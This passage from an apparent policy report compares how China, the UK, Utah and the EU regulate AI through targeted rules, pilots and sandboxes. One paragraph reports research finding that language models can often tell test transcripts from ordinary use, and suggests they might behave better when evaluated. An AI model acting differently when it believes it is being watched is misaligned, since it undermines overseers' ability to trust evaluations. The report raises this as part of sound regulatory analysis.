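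Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and other ministries gave their views. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven bodies signed the final rule, including the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Zhang reads the result as a compromise in which officials who wanted AI to develop prevailed over those who wanted strict control.

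A simpler explanation is that the CAC dropped "true and accurate" to correct a technical mistake. The exemption for services not open to the public is better evidence for Zhang's reading, since regulators could have applied a duty of reasonable care to those services too.

The correction came more from the consultation than from the rule's narrow scope, since a legislature that publishes a draft of a comprehensive law can also discover that one of its standards is impossible to meet. The CAC's advantage was that it could change the text within three months, without reopening negotiations on other subjects.

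### The companion rule and the missing agents

The companion rule went through a similar revision. The December 2025 draft covered human-like AI in general. It required providers to tell users prominently that they were talking to an AI, according to China Daily, and to have a person take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked about suicide.

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the draft rule with the final text article by article. The final rule covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. In an emergency, providers must now take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but no employee has to take over the chat. The agencies also added childcare to the list of uses they want to encourage,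 which already included care for the elderly.

The protections for children are stricter than in the draft. Instead of a single "minor mode", providers must offer several modes for different age groups. Children under 14 need a parent's consent. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members at all, or generate content for them that could encourage unsafe behaviour or extreme emotions.

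Two of China's largest chatbot apps then withdrew far more than virtual partners. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance's Doubao told users on 3 July that its agent feature would go offline on 15 July, the day the rule took effect. Alibaba's Qwen announced the next day that it would disable "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created agents on 10 July, and its wider agent functions on 15 July.

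An agent on these apps was a chatbot with a fixed name, personality and set of skills. Some were companions or role-play characters, while others were tutors or assistants for particular tasks. The companies made some and users made the rest. Qwen's users lost access to their agents' settings and past conversations. Doubao set a deadline of 15 October, after which users could no longer view or recover the data in the app.

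Doubao's notice attributed the change to "product function adjustments". Both withdrawals coincided with the start date of the new rule, and Chen's report links them to it. That link seems very likely, particularly since Qwen's notice singled out humanlike agents. It is less clear why the companies also withdrew tutors and work assistants, which the rule exempts as long as they provide no sustained emotional interaction.

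The companies may have closed the feature because they could not reliably tell the exempt agents from the others. A user can turn a homework tutor into a confidant in one evening, and nobody at ByteDance reviews that conversation beforehand. To keep the feature, the companies might have had to monitor millions of chats for signs of attachment and check the age of everyone who created a character, which would have cost more than closing it. They may also have had a commercial motive, since a company can use a new rule as a reason to drop a product it no longer wants.

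If uncertainty was the reason, narrowing the rule's text did little to narrow its effect. The agencies had taken care to protect tutors and assistants, but users lost them anyway. Narrow rules on general-purpose AI are difficult because a rule can single out one use, while the company has to make a product with many uses comply. The withdrawal protected minors who might have become attached to a virtual partner, but it also meant that adults who had spent months on a writing assistant lost it because of a risk that had little to do with them.

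### Know-how or a signal to industry

Sheehan and Zhang draw different lessons from this sequence. Sheehan argues that a series of targeted rules builds regulators' know-how and gives them reusable tools. He compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each later rule easier to construct. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, makes a similar point about an earlier period. In an interview with Legal Daily, which China Daily published in English as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), he says China's experience with social media, online games and e-commerce produced a stock of tools that AI regulators could reuse.

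The reuse is plain from the rules themselves, but the growth in regulators' know-how is harder to demonstrate. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan treats these meetings as an awkward but probably necessary start, through which officials learn what they don't know and whom to hire. His evidence shows how little the regulators knew at first, but not how much they have learned since. He also leaves open whether the filings are useful to them.

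The 2024 tests for chatbots are far more technical than anything in the 2021 rule, so the expertise behind the rules has grown. But that expertise may sit outside the CAC, which often relies on specialists from institutes under other ministries. The best-documented changes also had little to do with the registry. ChatGPT's release prompted the generative AI draft, and consultation softened it. Sheehan's argument would be stronger with an example of a rule that the CAC changed because of something it found in companies' filings.

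Zhang argues that one purpose of China's AI rules is to inform investors. She draws on the legal theorist Richard McAdams, who holds that laws influence people through the information they convey as well as through penalties. In China, she argues, policy often outranks law, agencies have wide discretion, and ministries send conflicting signals. Investors can therefore learn from a text that several ministries have negotiated what the leadership wants and how strictly officials are likely to enforce the rules.

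Investors badly needed that information in 2023. The government's campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than $1 trillion, and the economy was weak. Zhang concludes that the generative AI rule reassured industry while offering the public little protection. Much of it restates existing law. For example, it forbids developers to infringe intellectual property when they train models but does not define infringement. The state also has little reason to be strict, because it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. The rules remain strict only on control over information.

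Zhang warns that this leniency could produce a longer regulatory lag than in the West. She expects Chinese officials to respond decisively once a danger is clear. But the worst risks of AI are uncertain, and the harm may be irreversible by the time the leadership sees its full extent.

The two arguments are largely compatible. A regulator can become more skilled while using its skills mainly to control speech, and rules that do little to protect the public can still leave behind a registry that a stricter government could use. The arguments differ on what other countries should copy. If Zhang is right, a foreign government that adopts the Chinese sequence for safety may get the regulatory procedures but little of the protection it wanted.

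Her claim that the rules protect little best fits the generative AI rule, one of her main examples. It fits the recommendation rule less well, because that rule protects delivery workers and gives users the right to switch the algorithm off. The later companion rule partly fits her claim. The agencies narrowed its scope and added encouragement for industry, but they also banned virtual partners for minors, which is hard to read as a signal of support for the companies that sell them. How well these provisions protect people depends on enforcement, and so far the authorities have been most visibly strict about what chatbots may say.

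### The AI law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year, and Chinese scholars expected the law to build on and broaden the existing rules. That August, DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) analysed an expert proposal for the law's text. More than three years later, Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

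Many Chinese lawyers support this approach, which they call *xiao kuai ling* ("small, fast and nimble") legislation. The state makes short rules on single problems, starting with the most urgent. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the Legal Daily interview that industries use AI so differently that separate rules suit them better, whereas a law covering everything risks containing only empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and experimental rules provide experience for a unified law later.

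Zhi would write that law once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the present rules work in practice. Legislators can meet the last two conditions, but they may not be able to meet the first, at least while the technology is changing this quickly, and a government that insisted on it could wait indefinitely. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it gets harder with each year of waiting because habits form around the existing rules. The state-media articles that opposed an early law gave a related reason, that a systematic law would be too rigid for such rapid change.

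This objection depends on what kind of law legislators have in mind. Proposals by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law are about 30 pages each. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would set out principles, prohibited uses and a list of high-risk activities, and leave most of the detail to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for three more statutes alongside it, on risk, innovation and the state's own use of AI. A short law like this would be less likely to go out of date, but it would also settle fewer questions.

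The delay may also have institutional causes. The CAC can already regulate chatbots under existing statutes, so it loses little by waiting. A national law would have to go through the State Council and the legislature, and would probably reopen the question of which ministry leads. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC, which mainly regulates online content, could remain the lead regulator once rules extended to subjects such as self-driving cars and frontier research.

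Official statements became noticeably, though gradually, more supportive of AI legislation during 2026. In March the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that one of the committee's legislative officials signalled a tailored approach in April. On 11 May the State Council published a legislative plan calling for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. The plan also covers separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and major applications, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

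The Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It listed AI among its preparatory projects, meaning that the responsible bodies research and draft a text and the committee reviews it if circumstances allow. The NDRC promised in July to speed up the law, and on 3 November one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of "foundational, comprehensive" legislation that would provide the main framework for China's AI rules. None of these commitments included a date. Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, as People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. The domestic law was still in preparation at that point.

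The economic planning agency has become a prominent public voice for the law, and both legislative plans describe the law's subject as the "healthy development" of AI. This emphasis on growth may matter, and it fits Zhang's account. Meanwhile, legislators are adding AI provisions to other laws. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), they have added some to the Cybersecurity Law, and a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

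A comprehensive law would probably keep much of what the CAC has built. Zhi wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation, which he thinks would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. The Nanjing proposal would leave the details to ministry rules, including the kind the CAC already issues. In either case, the registry that began with news feeds could become part of the law for frontier models. Legislators would then have to decide whether influence on public opinion is still the right test for who must file.

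## What pilots and sandboxes teach regulators

The CAC has tested its AI rules mainly by publishing drafts and rewriting them after companies object. In other fields, Chinese ministries often try a policy in a few places first. In such a pilot, officials choose a site, which may be a city, a county or a group of firms, and either suspend a rule there or apply a trial rule that is in force nowhere else. They observe the results for a time, then extend the policy, change it or let it lapse.

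### Local experiments under central control

Sebastian Heilmann's *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) describes a process that lets local officials take the initiative while the centre keeps ultimate control. His main case is the reform of China's state-owned enterprises after 1978. Until the mid-1990s, officials repeatedly experimented with financial incentives and new corporate forms, but left the enterprises' political protection in place. Heilmann accepts that this was wasteful in narrow economic terms, because the enterprises went on misusing resources. But the experiments gave officials practice with new methods and weakened the interests and beliefs that blocked bigger changes. When the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization forced a decision, the government already knew a good deal about what might work.

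In China, local initiatives failed without support from above. Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, explains that senior leaders set the priorities, protect or stop local innovators, and decide which results spread. He also warns against treating a whole country as good or bad at learning, since China adapted quickly in foreign trade but hardly at all in fighting corruption. Experiments also did much less for social goods, which need public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. AI safety is arguably closer to those goods than to trade.

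Two of his observations matter for any regulator that wants to copy the method. First, analysts cannot observe policy learning as it happens, so they infer it afterwards from changes in the debate and the policies. Second, the learning took a long time. Chinese officials could tinker with state enterprises for nearly two decades because the private economy was growing fast enough to relieve the pressure.

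### Why pilots look better than the policies they test

Heilmann worked from cases, while Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, tried to measure the whole system. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned "experimentation points" or "experimental zones", and sorted them into 633 experiments under 98 central ministries and commissions. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years, and about 54% became national policies. The government usually let the others fade out without announcing that they had failed.

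China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country. To check, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in each experiment's test sites with output per person in places that took no part, using figures from the year before the experiment began. For each experiment they calculated

t = (y₁ − y₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where y₁ is the average output per person in the test sites and y₀ the average elsewhere, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of places. A positive t means that the test sites were richer, and a large t means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

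The test sites were richer in 80.7% of the experiments. In about half of all experiments, the gap was statistically significant at the 10% level.

Experiments led by a single ministry were slightly more skewed toward rich places than those that needed several (an average t of 2.84 against 2.65). We would expect the opposite if rich places were chosen because their governments are better at running complicated trials, though there could be other good reasons to choose them. The skew was also larger when the government had not planned a national rollout in advance, which is when it most needed an unbiased answer.

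Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to political incentives. Local leaders were 22.3% more likely to be promoted if they had taken part in a successful experiment, but a failed one brought no such benefit. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province after someone who had worked there became minister.

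Local officials also tried harder during a trial. The two economists compared a participating county's spending in the budget category relevant to the experiment with its spending in other categories, other counties' spending in the same category, and spending in earlier years. Spending in the relevant category rose by about 5%, and by more where leaders had stronger career incentives. Counties that had not taken part in the trials showed no such increase when the policies went national.

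Both habits inflate the apparent success of a policy:

effect in the pilot = average national effect + advantage of the chosen places + effect of the extra effort

A government deciding whether to adopt a policy nationally needs to know its average national effect, but a pilot's result is the sum of that effect and two other terms. The government could still decide well if it subtracted those terms, but Wang and Yang found that Beijing did not fully do so. Some test counties received windfalls from land sales for reasons unrelated to the policy on trial. If such a windfall doubled a county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025) call the central government "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the outcomes.

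After national rollout, the effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller than in the pilots. A policy that appeared to add one percentage point to growth in the test sites would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because a county that alone offers easier business permits can attract firms from its neighbours, but loses this advantage once every county offers them.

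One experiment shows how a wider choice of sites can help. From 2003, the government let provinces administer some counties' finances directly, bypassing the cities between them. The first counties were much richer than average, and the richer counties gained. Later rounds added poorer counties, whose economies did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that national adoption would have produced winners and losers and no net gain. The government did not extend the policy when the experiment ended in 2015. If officials had stopped the experiment after two years, they could easily have decided to extend the policy.

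These figures concern economic growth, so they can't be applied directly to safety rules. The study also didn't test whether China would have done better without pilots. But American trials of energy-saving programmes and of "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour, overstated the effects at scale, as the Chinese pilots did.

Local policy experiments in China may have become less informative since 2013. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. Before 2013, officials who introduced more new policies had better chances of promotion. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly with central orders gained a similar one. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, which leaves less variation to learn from. By contrast, *Policy Experimentation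 under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which is based on two city-level experiments to attract foreign investment, argues that experimentation has not necessarily declined but that pressure from the centre has made it compulsory. An official who must run an experiment, and whose career depends on pleasing the centre, seems even less likely to report that it failed.

### Driverless cars

Autonomous driving is the strongest Chinese case of pilots that led to new rules. Traffic law is written for human drivers, so a company can't launch a driverless taxi and wait for regulators to react. In DigiChina's forum on China's latest Five-Year Plan, Angela Zhang explains that the state had to act first, so it created bounded test zones, authorised pilots and gradually developed rules on liability, insurance and technical standards.

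China's 2018 national rules let cities open selected roads for testing self-driving cars. A company had to test its car on a closed course first, keep a safety driver in the seat, and carry at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance per vehicle. Beijing set up a large demonstration zone in its southern suburbs in 2020 and later allowed companies there to charge fares and remove the safety driver.

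Shenzhen then set liability rules in a local regulation that has been in force since August 2022. If a car with a driver causes an accident, the driver is liable. If a fully autonomous car without a driver causes one, its owner or manager must compensate the victim but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. Shenzhen could set these rules because the national legislature lets special economic zones depart from some national rules. A city without that power could have tested the same cars and learned much less about liability.

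The national government adopted the method in November 2023, when four ministries announced a pilot for more highly automated cars. In December 2025 it approved the first two car models that can drive themselves under limited conditions, each on specified roads in one city. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, would write the process into national law. Zhang reports that robotaxis have expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six US cities that have commercial service, although American companies began experimenting years earlier. She credits China's hierarchical system, which can align legislation, approvals and local trials once the government decides that an industry is strategic.

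This sequence is close to the evidence of learning a sceptic would want, because later rules cover questions the early ones left open. It is less clear how much the accident data influenced the later rules, or whether officials would have written much the same text after a few meetings with carmakers and insurers.

The biases that Wang and Yang describe probably apply here too. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou are among the richest cities in China, with wide and carefully mapped roads. Beijing also fitted junctions in its zone with sensors that send information to the cars. A low accident rate there is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a poor county without such sensors.

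Driving has features that make a pilot informative. A crash happens at a known place and time, and investigators can usually work out which vehicle was involved. Officials can limit how many cars run, on which roads and in what weather. If something goes wrong, the city can order the fleet off the road the same day.

AI in finance lacks some of these features. In December 2019 the People's Bank of China began a pilot scheme for financial technology in Beijing, and in 2020 it added Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and several other places. Banks and their technology partners proposed products, many of which used machine learning to assess borrowers or detect fraud. The central bank published a description of each product for public comment before its trial.

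Officials can limit a lending model to a few thousand customers as easily as they can limit a taxi to a district, but the trial can end before anyone sees the harm. A bad loan may take years to default, and a model that works in a growing economy may fail in a recession. If many banks later adopt the same model, they may also make the same mistake at once, which a trial at one bank can't show.

### What the Five-Year Plan endorses

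China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) on 12 March 2026 (China Daily, 2026). In it, the government pledges to "explore" sandbox and trigger-based supervision, and to advance legislation on intelligent driving, biomedicine and low-altitude aviation.

Zhang points out that a trigger lets the state wait, while a sandbox requires it to act first. Chatbots could spread without permission, so a trigger was possible, but driverless taxis needed a sandbox.

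Regulation of cars already on sale shows how a trigger works. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed in Anhui province shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering, and three people died. Eighteen days later the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do and to stop testing unfinished versions on customers. That is a very short lag, but it is counted from a fatal crash. Zhang adds that such sudden shifts in regulation can frighten investors, as the earlier campaign against technology companies did.

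The government's commitment to either method is fairly weak. "Explore" is a cautious word in a Chinese plan, and the sentence appears in a chapter on building up new industries, next to a promise of faster market access. The Plan's passage on AI oversight, in a different chapter, mentions neither sandboxes nor triggers. The government promises there to improve algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment, and to work toward managing risk throughout an AI system's life. Planners apparently see sandboxes mainly as a way to get products such as driverless cars onto the market, and expect to supervise AI models with the tools the CAC already has.

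### Sandboxes in Britain, Utah and the EU

The modern regulatory sandbox began in British finance, and governments have since adapted it to AI.

| Scheme | What a participant gets | Usual limits | Best sign of learning by the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial services (2016) | Restricted licence, individual guidance or a waiver | About six months, few customers | Seldom measured |
| Utah AI laboratory (2024) | Agreement that softens penalties | 12 months, renewable once, as first enacted | 2025 law on mental-health chatbots |
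| EU AI Act (2024) | Guidance and protection from the Act's fines | Set in a plan for each project | Spain's compliance guides |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in June 2016. A firm had to show that its product was new, would benefit consumers and was ready for testing. The FCA gave each successful applicant a case officer and agreed safeguards with it, such as a cap on the number of customers or a promise of compensation. The FCA's 2017 review reported that it had accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, that 41 firms had gone on to test, and that about 90% of the firms in the first round were moving toward a wider launch.

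That figure can't show what the sandbox achieved, because the FCA picked promising firms that were ready and then gave them case officers to help. The Chinese pilots had the same two biases, since they took place in rich counties and received extra local spending.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) later made a better comparison, though of a different outcome, the capital firms raised. Because firms entered in successive rounds, it could compare those already in the sandbox with similar firms outside it. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, and its probability of raising any capital by about half. Investors probably took acceptance as a sign of quality and of lower legal risk.

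This is good evidence that sandboxes help small firms raise money, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the FCA wrote better rules afterwards. Funding is easy to measure because investors leave records. To measure what the regulator learned, a study would have to compare what officials believed before and after a test and trace the difference into a rule. In 2025 the FCA started AI Live Testing, which supports firms as they use AI with real customers and gives the FCA a chance to collect that evidence for AI.

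Utah's scheme looks more promising on this point. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", in which the office picks a subject, studies it with companies and experts, and recommends legislation. A company can also apply for an agreement that reduces the penalties it could face while testing its product. The office began with mental health, and one of its first agreements concerned a chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising in their conversations, and bans the sale of users' health information.

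The laboratory's work therefore led to a later rule, something that can't be shown for most sandboxes. But the legislature acted only months after the office signed its first agreement, too soon for the trial to have produced much. The rule was probably based mostly on the office's interviews with clinicians and companies. If so, the useful feature was a small team with a mandate to study one subject and report to legislators, and a state could set up such a team without exempting anyone from its rules.

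In January 2026 Utah announced a bolder trial, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system issues renewals on its own. This gives officials a clear point to stop, but 250 renewals are too few to reveal a rare, dangerous error.

The AI Act requires every EU member state to take part in at least one AI sandbox. The version adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2026. Few countries had a working scheme by the end of 2025, and legislators extended the deadline when they amended the Act. The Act also requires governments to give their sandboxes sufficient resources but sets no minimum number of staff, so a country could comply by assigning only a handful of officials.

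A company and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on the market. The company must still obey the law and pay for any harm it causes, but the authority won't fine it under the Act if it follows the plan and the official guidance in good faith. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to show that it complies. Each authority reports once a year to the European Commission's AI Office and to a board of national representatives. The exit reports could be very useful to regulators in other countries, but the public sees one only if the company and the authority agree.

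Spain started early, with a royal decree in November 2023. It selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and in December of that year its AI supervisory agency published compliance guides that drew on the project. Such guides show that officials learned how to explain the rules, but not that any rule was wrong. A national sandbox also has little power to correct a flawed rule, because the Act belongs to the EU legislature. Spanish officials who find a badly drafted article can only report it, whereas Shenzhen could write its own liability rule after watching driverless cars.

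### Why frontier models are harder to confine

None of these schemes had to contain a product that people could copy or reach from anywhere. A city can keep a taxi within a district, but if a company restricts an online model to one country, users elsewhere can get around the restriction, and an attack planned with the model can hit a computer on another continent. If the company releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and no regulator can then end the trial.

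There are also very few frontier developers. Wang and Yang could detect a bias in Chinese pilots because they had hundreds of experiments and many places to compare. A regulator with five or ten developers can't form a sensible comparison group, and each company knows that its results may decide the rule. Sandboxes also offer these companies little, because small firms join for access to the regulator and credibility with investors, which a company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need.

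The length of pilots is also a problem. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 180-fold during the 27 months of an average Chinese pilot. Even at the older rate, a doubling every seven months, they grow more than 14-fold. A six-month British test is more realistic, since horizons would only roughly triple at the faster rate, but companies would probably have replaced the tested model by the time officials read the results.

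A short test with few users can also miss rare harms. If a harm does not occur in n independent uses, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. If 10,000 people try a model and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 30,000 of 100 million users would be seriously harmed.

Models may add another bias. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. A model that can recognise a test could behave better during it, much as a county government spends more while Beijing is watching. Recognising a test doesn't prove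 that a model changes its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to trust.

### Staged release as a pilot

Defenders of pilots can reply that a model doesn't need a geographical boundary. A developer can give a limited group of users some of its functions, watch what they do, and then decide whether to widen access. The users take the place of the pilot city, and the conditions of access serve as the trial rule. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the company can record every use and withdraw the model within hours, so it has more control over the model than a city has over a fleet of cars.

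OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to generate propaganda or spam. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May and August, and looked for misuse between releases. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model. But two graduate students had already released their own copy of the largest version in August. A staged release holds back a capability only until someone else supplies it, so a rule that binds one developer does little if a rival publishes comparable weights.

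Anthropic used a different kind of staged release in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems before others gained similar tools. This early access was valuable regardless of what anyone learned from it.

In both cases the company chose the users, set the conditions and decided when to go further. To call such a release a pilot, a regulator would have to take over at least some of those decisions and have the legal power to delay the next stage. Supervised testing by government institutes can supply part of the evidence, but laboratory tests can't show how millions of people will use a model.

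The Chinese pilots suggest how to make a staged release more informative. Developers will tend to start with careful customers and assign their best staff to monitor them, which would make the results look better, just as rich counties and extra spending did in the pilots. A regulator could choose some of the early users itself, including inexperienced ones. It could also require the developer to keep the same level of monitoring after the wider release, or give the results less weight if the developer won't. Finally, it could write down beforehand which findings would stop the next stage, because a company that has already announced a launch date will find reasons to keep to it.

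Regulators can also pilot the duties they plan to impose on developers, which avoids most of the problems of confinement. Two or three companies could use a draft incident-reporting form for six months, or let inspectors test a procedure for examining safety records. Officials would soon learn which questions produce useful answers and how many staff they need to read them, and they could correct the form without recalling anything. They would still have to test it on smaller developers before making it compulsory, because the companies most likely to volunteer are those with large legal departments.

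## How EU experimentalist regimes compare results and revise rules

In fields such as water, electricity and drug approval, the EU has let each country pursue an agreed goal in its own way, then compared the results and revised the common rules. Charles Sabel, an American legal scholar, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist, call this experimentalist governance. No EU authority has as much control over member states as China's central government has over a pilot, where it approves the test sites, judges the results and decides whether the policy goes national.

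### Four steps and two conditions

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Member states and EU institutions jointly set a broad goal, such as "good" water, and ways to measure progress toward it.
2. National ministries and regulators pursue the goal as they see fit.
3. In return for this freedom, they report regularly and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of countries using other methods.
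4. The parties revise the goals, measures and procedures, and bring in new participants whose views have turned out to matter.

Sabel and Zeitlin define these steps by what they achieve, so an informal committee can serve the same function as a formal peer review. This may make the theory too easy to apply, since almost any EU law with a reporting duty and a review clause can look experimentalist.

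The cycle also needs two conditions. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning policymakers know they don't know how to reach their goal, or can't yet define it precisely. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) write in *Experimentalist governance* that policymakers have to discover both the goal and the method while solving the problem. The second is that nobody has enough power to impose a solution without considering the others' views.

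*Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing* (Rangoni and Zeitlin, 2021) cites earlier research on a poverty programme run by the international financial institutions. The programme had the formal structure of an experimentalist regime, but its officials felt no uncertainty about how to remedy poverty, so they had little interest in what individual countries reported. The countries knew this and participated only for form's sake.

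### The penalty default

Even under the right conditions, governments and companies may have little reason to be honest. Sabel and Zeitlin accept that participants in a peer review could make only a token effort or present misleading information. Their main answer is the "penalty default", an unattractive fallback that applies if the parties don't cooperate.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner introduced the idea in 1989 for contracts. When a contract doesn't cover some event, a court applies a default rule. If that rule disadvantages the party with more information, that party has a reason to disclose what it knows. Suppose a buyer's factory will have to close if a part arrives late, and the seller doesn't know this. If the law made sellers pay for every loss, the buyer could keep quiet and still be covered. If sellers owe only for losses they could foresee, the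 buyer has to reveal the risk to be covered.

When talks among regulators and power companies over EU electricity policy stalled, the European Commission periodically threatened to fall back on competition law, using its powers over antitrust, mergers and state aid. Competition cases deal with one company's conduct after the fact, so they could never have produced detailed rules for a shared grid, but the companies feared an unpredictable ruling more than a compromise.

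Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish penalty defaults from bargaining in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the government could do the job tolerably well itself if talks failed. Under a penalty default, the government's own solution would be bad for everyone. The threat is therefore frightening but open to doubt, because a regulator may hesitate to impose a solution that would damage its own policy.

### Water: agreeing on what "good" means

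In 2012, Sabel and Zeitlin illustrated their theory with the Water Framework Directive of 2000, which replaced seven detailed laws with one broad goal, "good status" for Europe's waters by 2015. The directive left much of the meaning of "good" to be settled later. Five months after it entered into force, national officials and the Commission set up the Common Implementation Strategy, a network of working groups that the directive did not mention. The groups write technical guidance and update it as countries gain experience.

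The most important comparison concerned measurement. Each country had its own biological tests, which typically express the condition of a river or lake as a ratio:

ecological quality ratio = value observed / value expected in undisturbed water of the same type

If an undisturbed stream has 20 kinds of pollution-sensitive insect and the stream under test has 14, the ratio is 0.7. Whether 0.7 counts as good depends on the country's threshold, and a government could meet its target by setting a lower threshold. Countries with similar waters therefore compared their thresholds, a process scientists call intercalibration (Poikane, Zampoukas and colleagues, 2014). Countries whose thresholds were clearly too lenient had to raise them. The Commission put the results into binding decisions in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2024. This is very close to the cycle in the theory, since comparing local methods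 led directly to a stricter common rule.

The list of surface-water pollutants changed more slowly. EU law requires a review every six years, but legislators updated the list in 2013 and not again until 2026. The Commission had proposed the later update in 2022, according to the Council of the EU, and it entered into force on 11 May 2026. It covers more pesticides, pharmaceuticals and "forever chemicals", and EUbusiness reports that it addresses microplastics for the first time.

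The water itself has hardly improved. The European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters in Europe* (2025) puts the share of surface waters in good or high ecological status at 39.6% in 2021, compared with 42.4% in the previous plans six years earlier. The newer figure lacks data from Finland and Hungary. Excluding them from the older figure lowers it to 40.5%, so the like-for-like decline was about one percentage point. The final deadline is now 2027.

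These numbers don't prove that the method failed. Rivers recover slowly from dams and fertiliser, and they might have become worse under the old laws. The cycle has clearly improved how countries measure water, but there is much less evidence that it has made the water cleaner. Local discretion may be part of the reason. *Ecological ambitions*, a study of the Netherlands, found that regional bodies had used their discretion to set limited ecological aims. More than 90% of surface waters in Dutch river basins are below good status.

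The directive's main text has also come up for revision, but comparisons between river basins did not prompt this. A scheduled evaluation concluded in 2019 that the law was largely fit for purpose, and the Commission left it unchanged. In December 2025, in a plan to secure critical raw materials, the Commission announced that it would revise the directive by mid-2026. According to *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (Abnett, 2026), this was partly a response to mining and metals companies, which said the law delayed permits for new mines. Wetlands International Europe points out that the Commission asked for evidence only in March 2026, three months later. Five environmental groups, including EEB, complained to the European Ombudsman in September, noting in their complaint that the announcement came without warning (EEB, 2026).

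The mining companies may have a good case, but the Commission committed to a revision before gathering the evidence, which reverses the order in Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle.

### Electricity: three choices about cross-border cables

Electricity provides better evidence for the theory. In the late 1990s, the cables between European countries could not carry all the power traders wanted to send, and regulators did not know how best to ration the capacity. In 1998 the Commission created the Florence Forum, which brings together regulators, grid operators, power exchanges, generators and large consumers twice a year. Rangoni and Zeitlin used documents and 25 interviews to trace three successive choices.

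The forum first considered the choice between administrative rationing and auctions. Many grid operators served whoever asked first, cut all requests in proportion, or honoured old long-term contracts, all of which favoured established companies. The Commission, traders and countries such as Britain and Spain wanted auctions, while France, Italy and especially Germany resisted. An early auction scheme on the French-Spanish border gave the forum a working example. By 2000 even Germany's government and companies had agreed to auctions, and a law made them compulsory in 2003.

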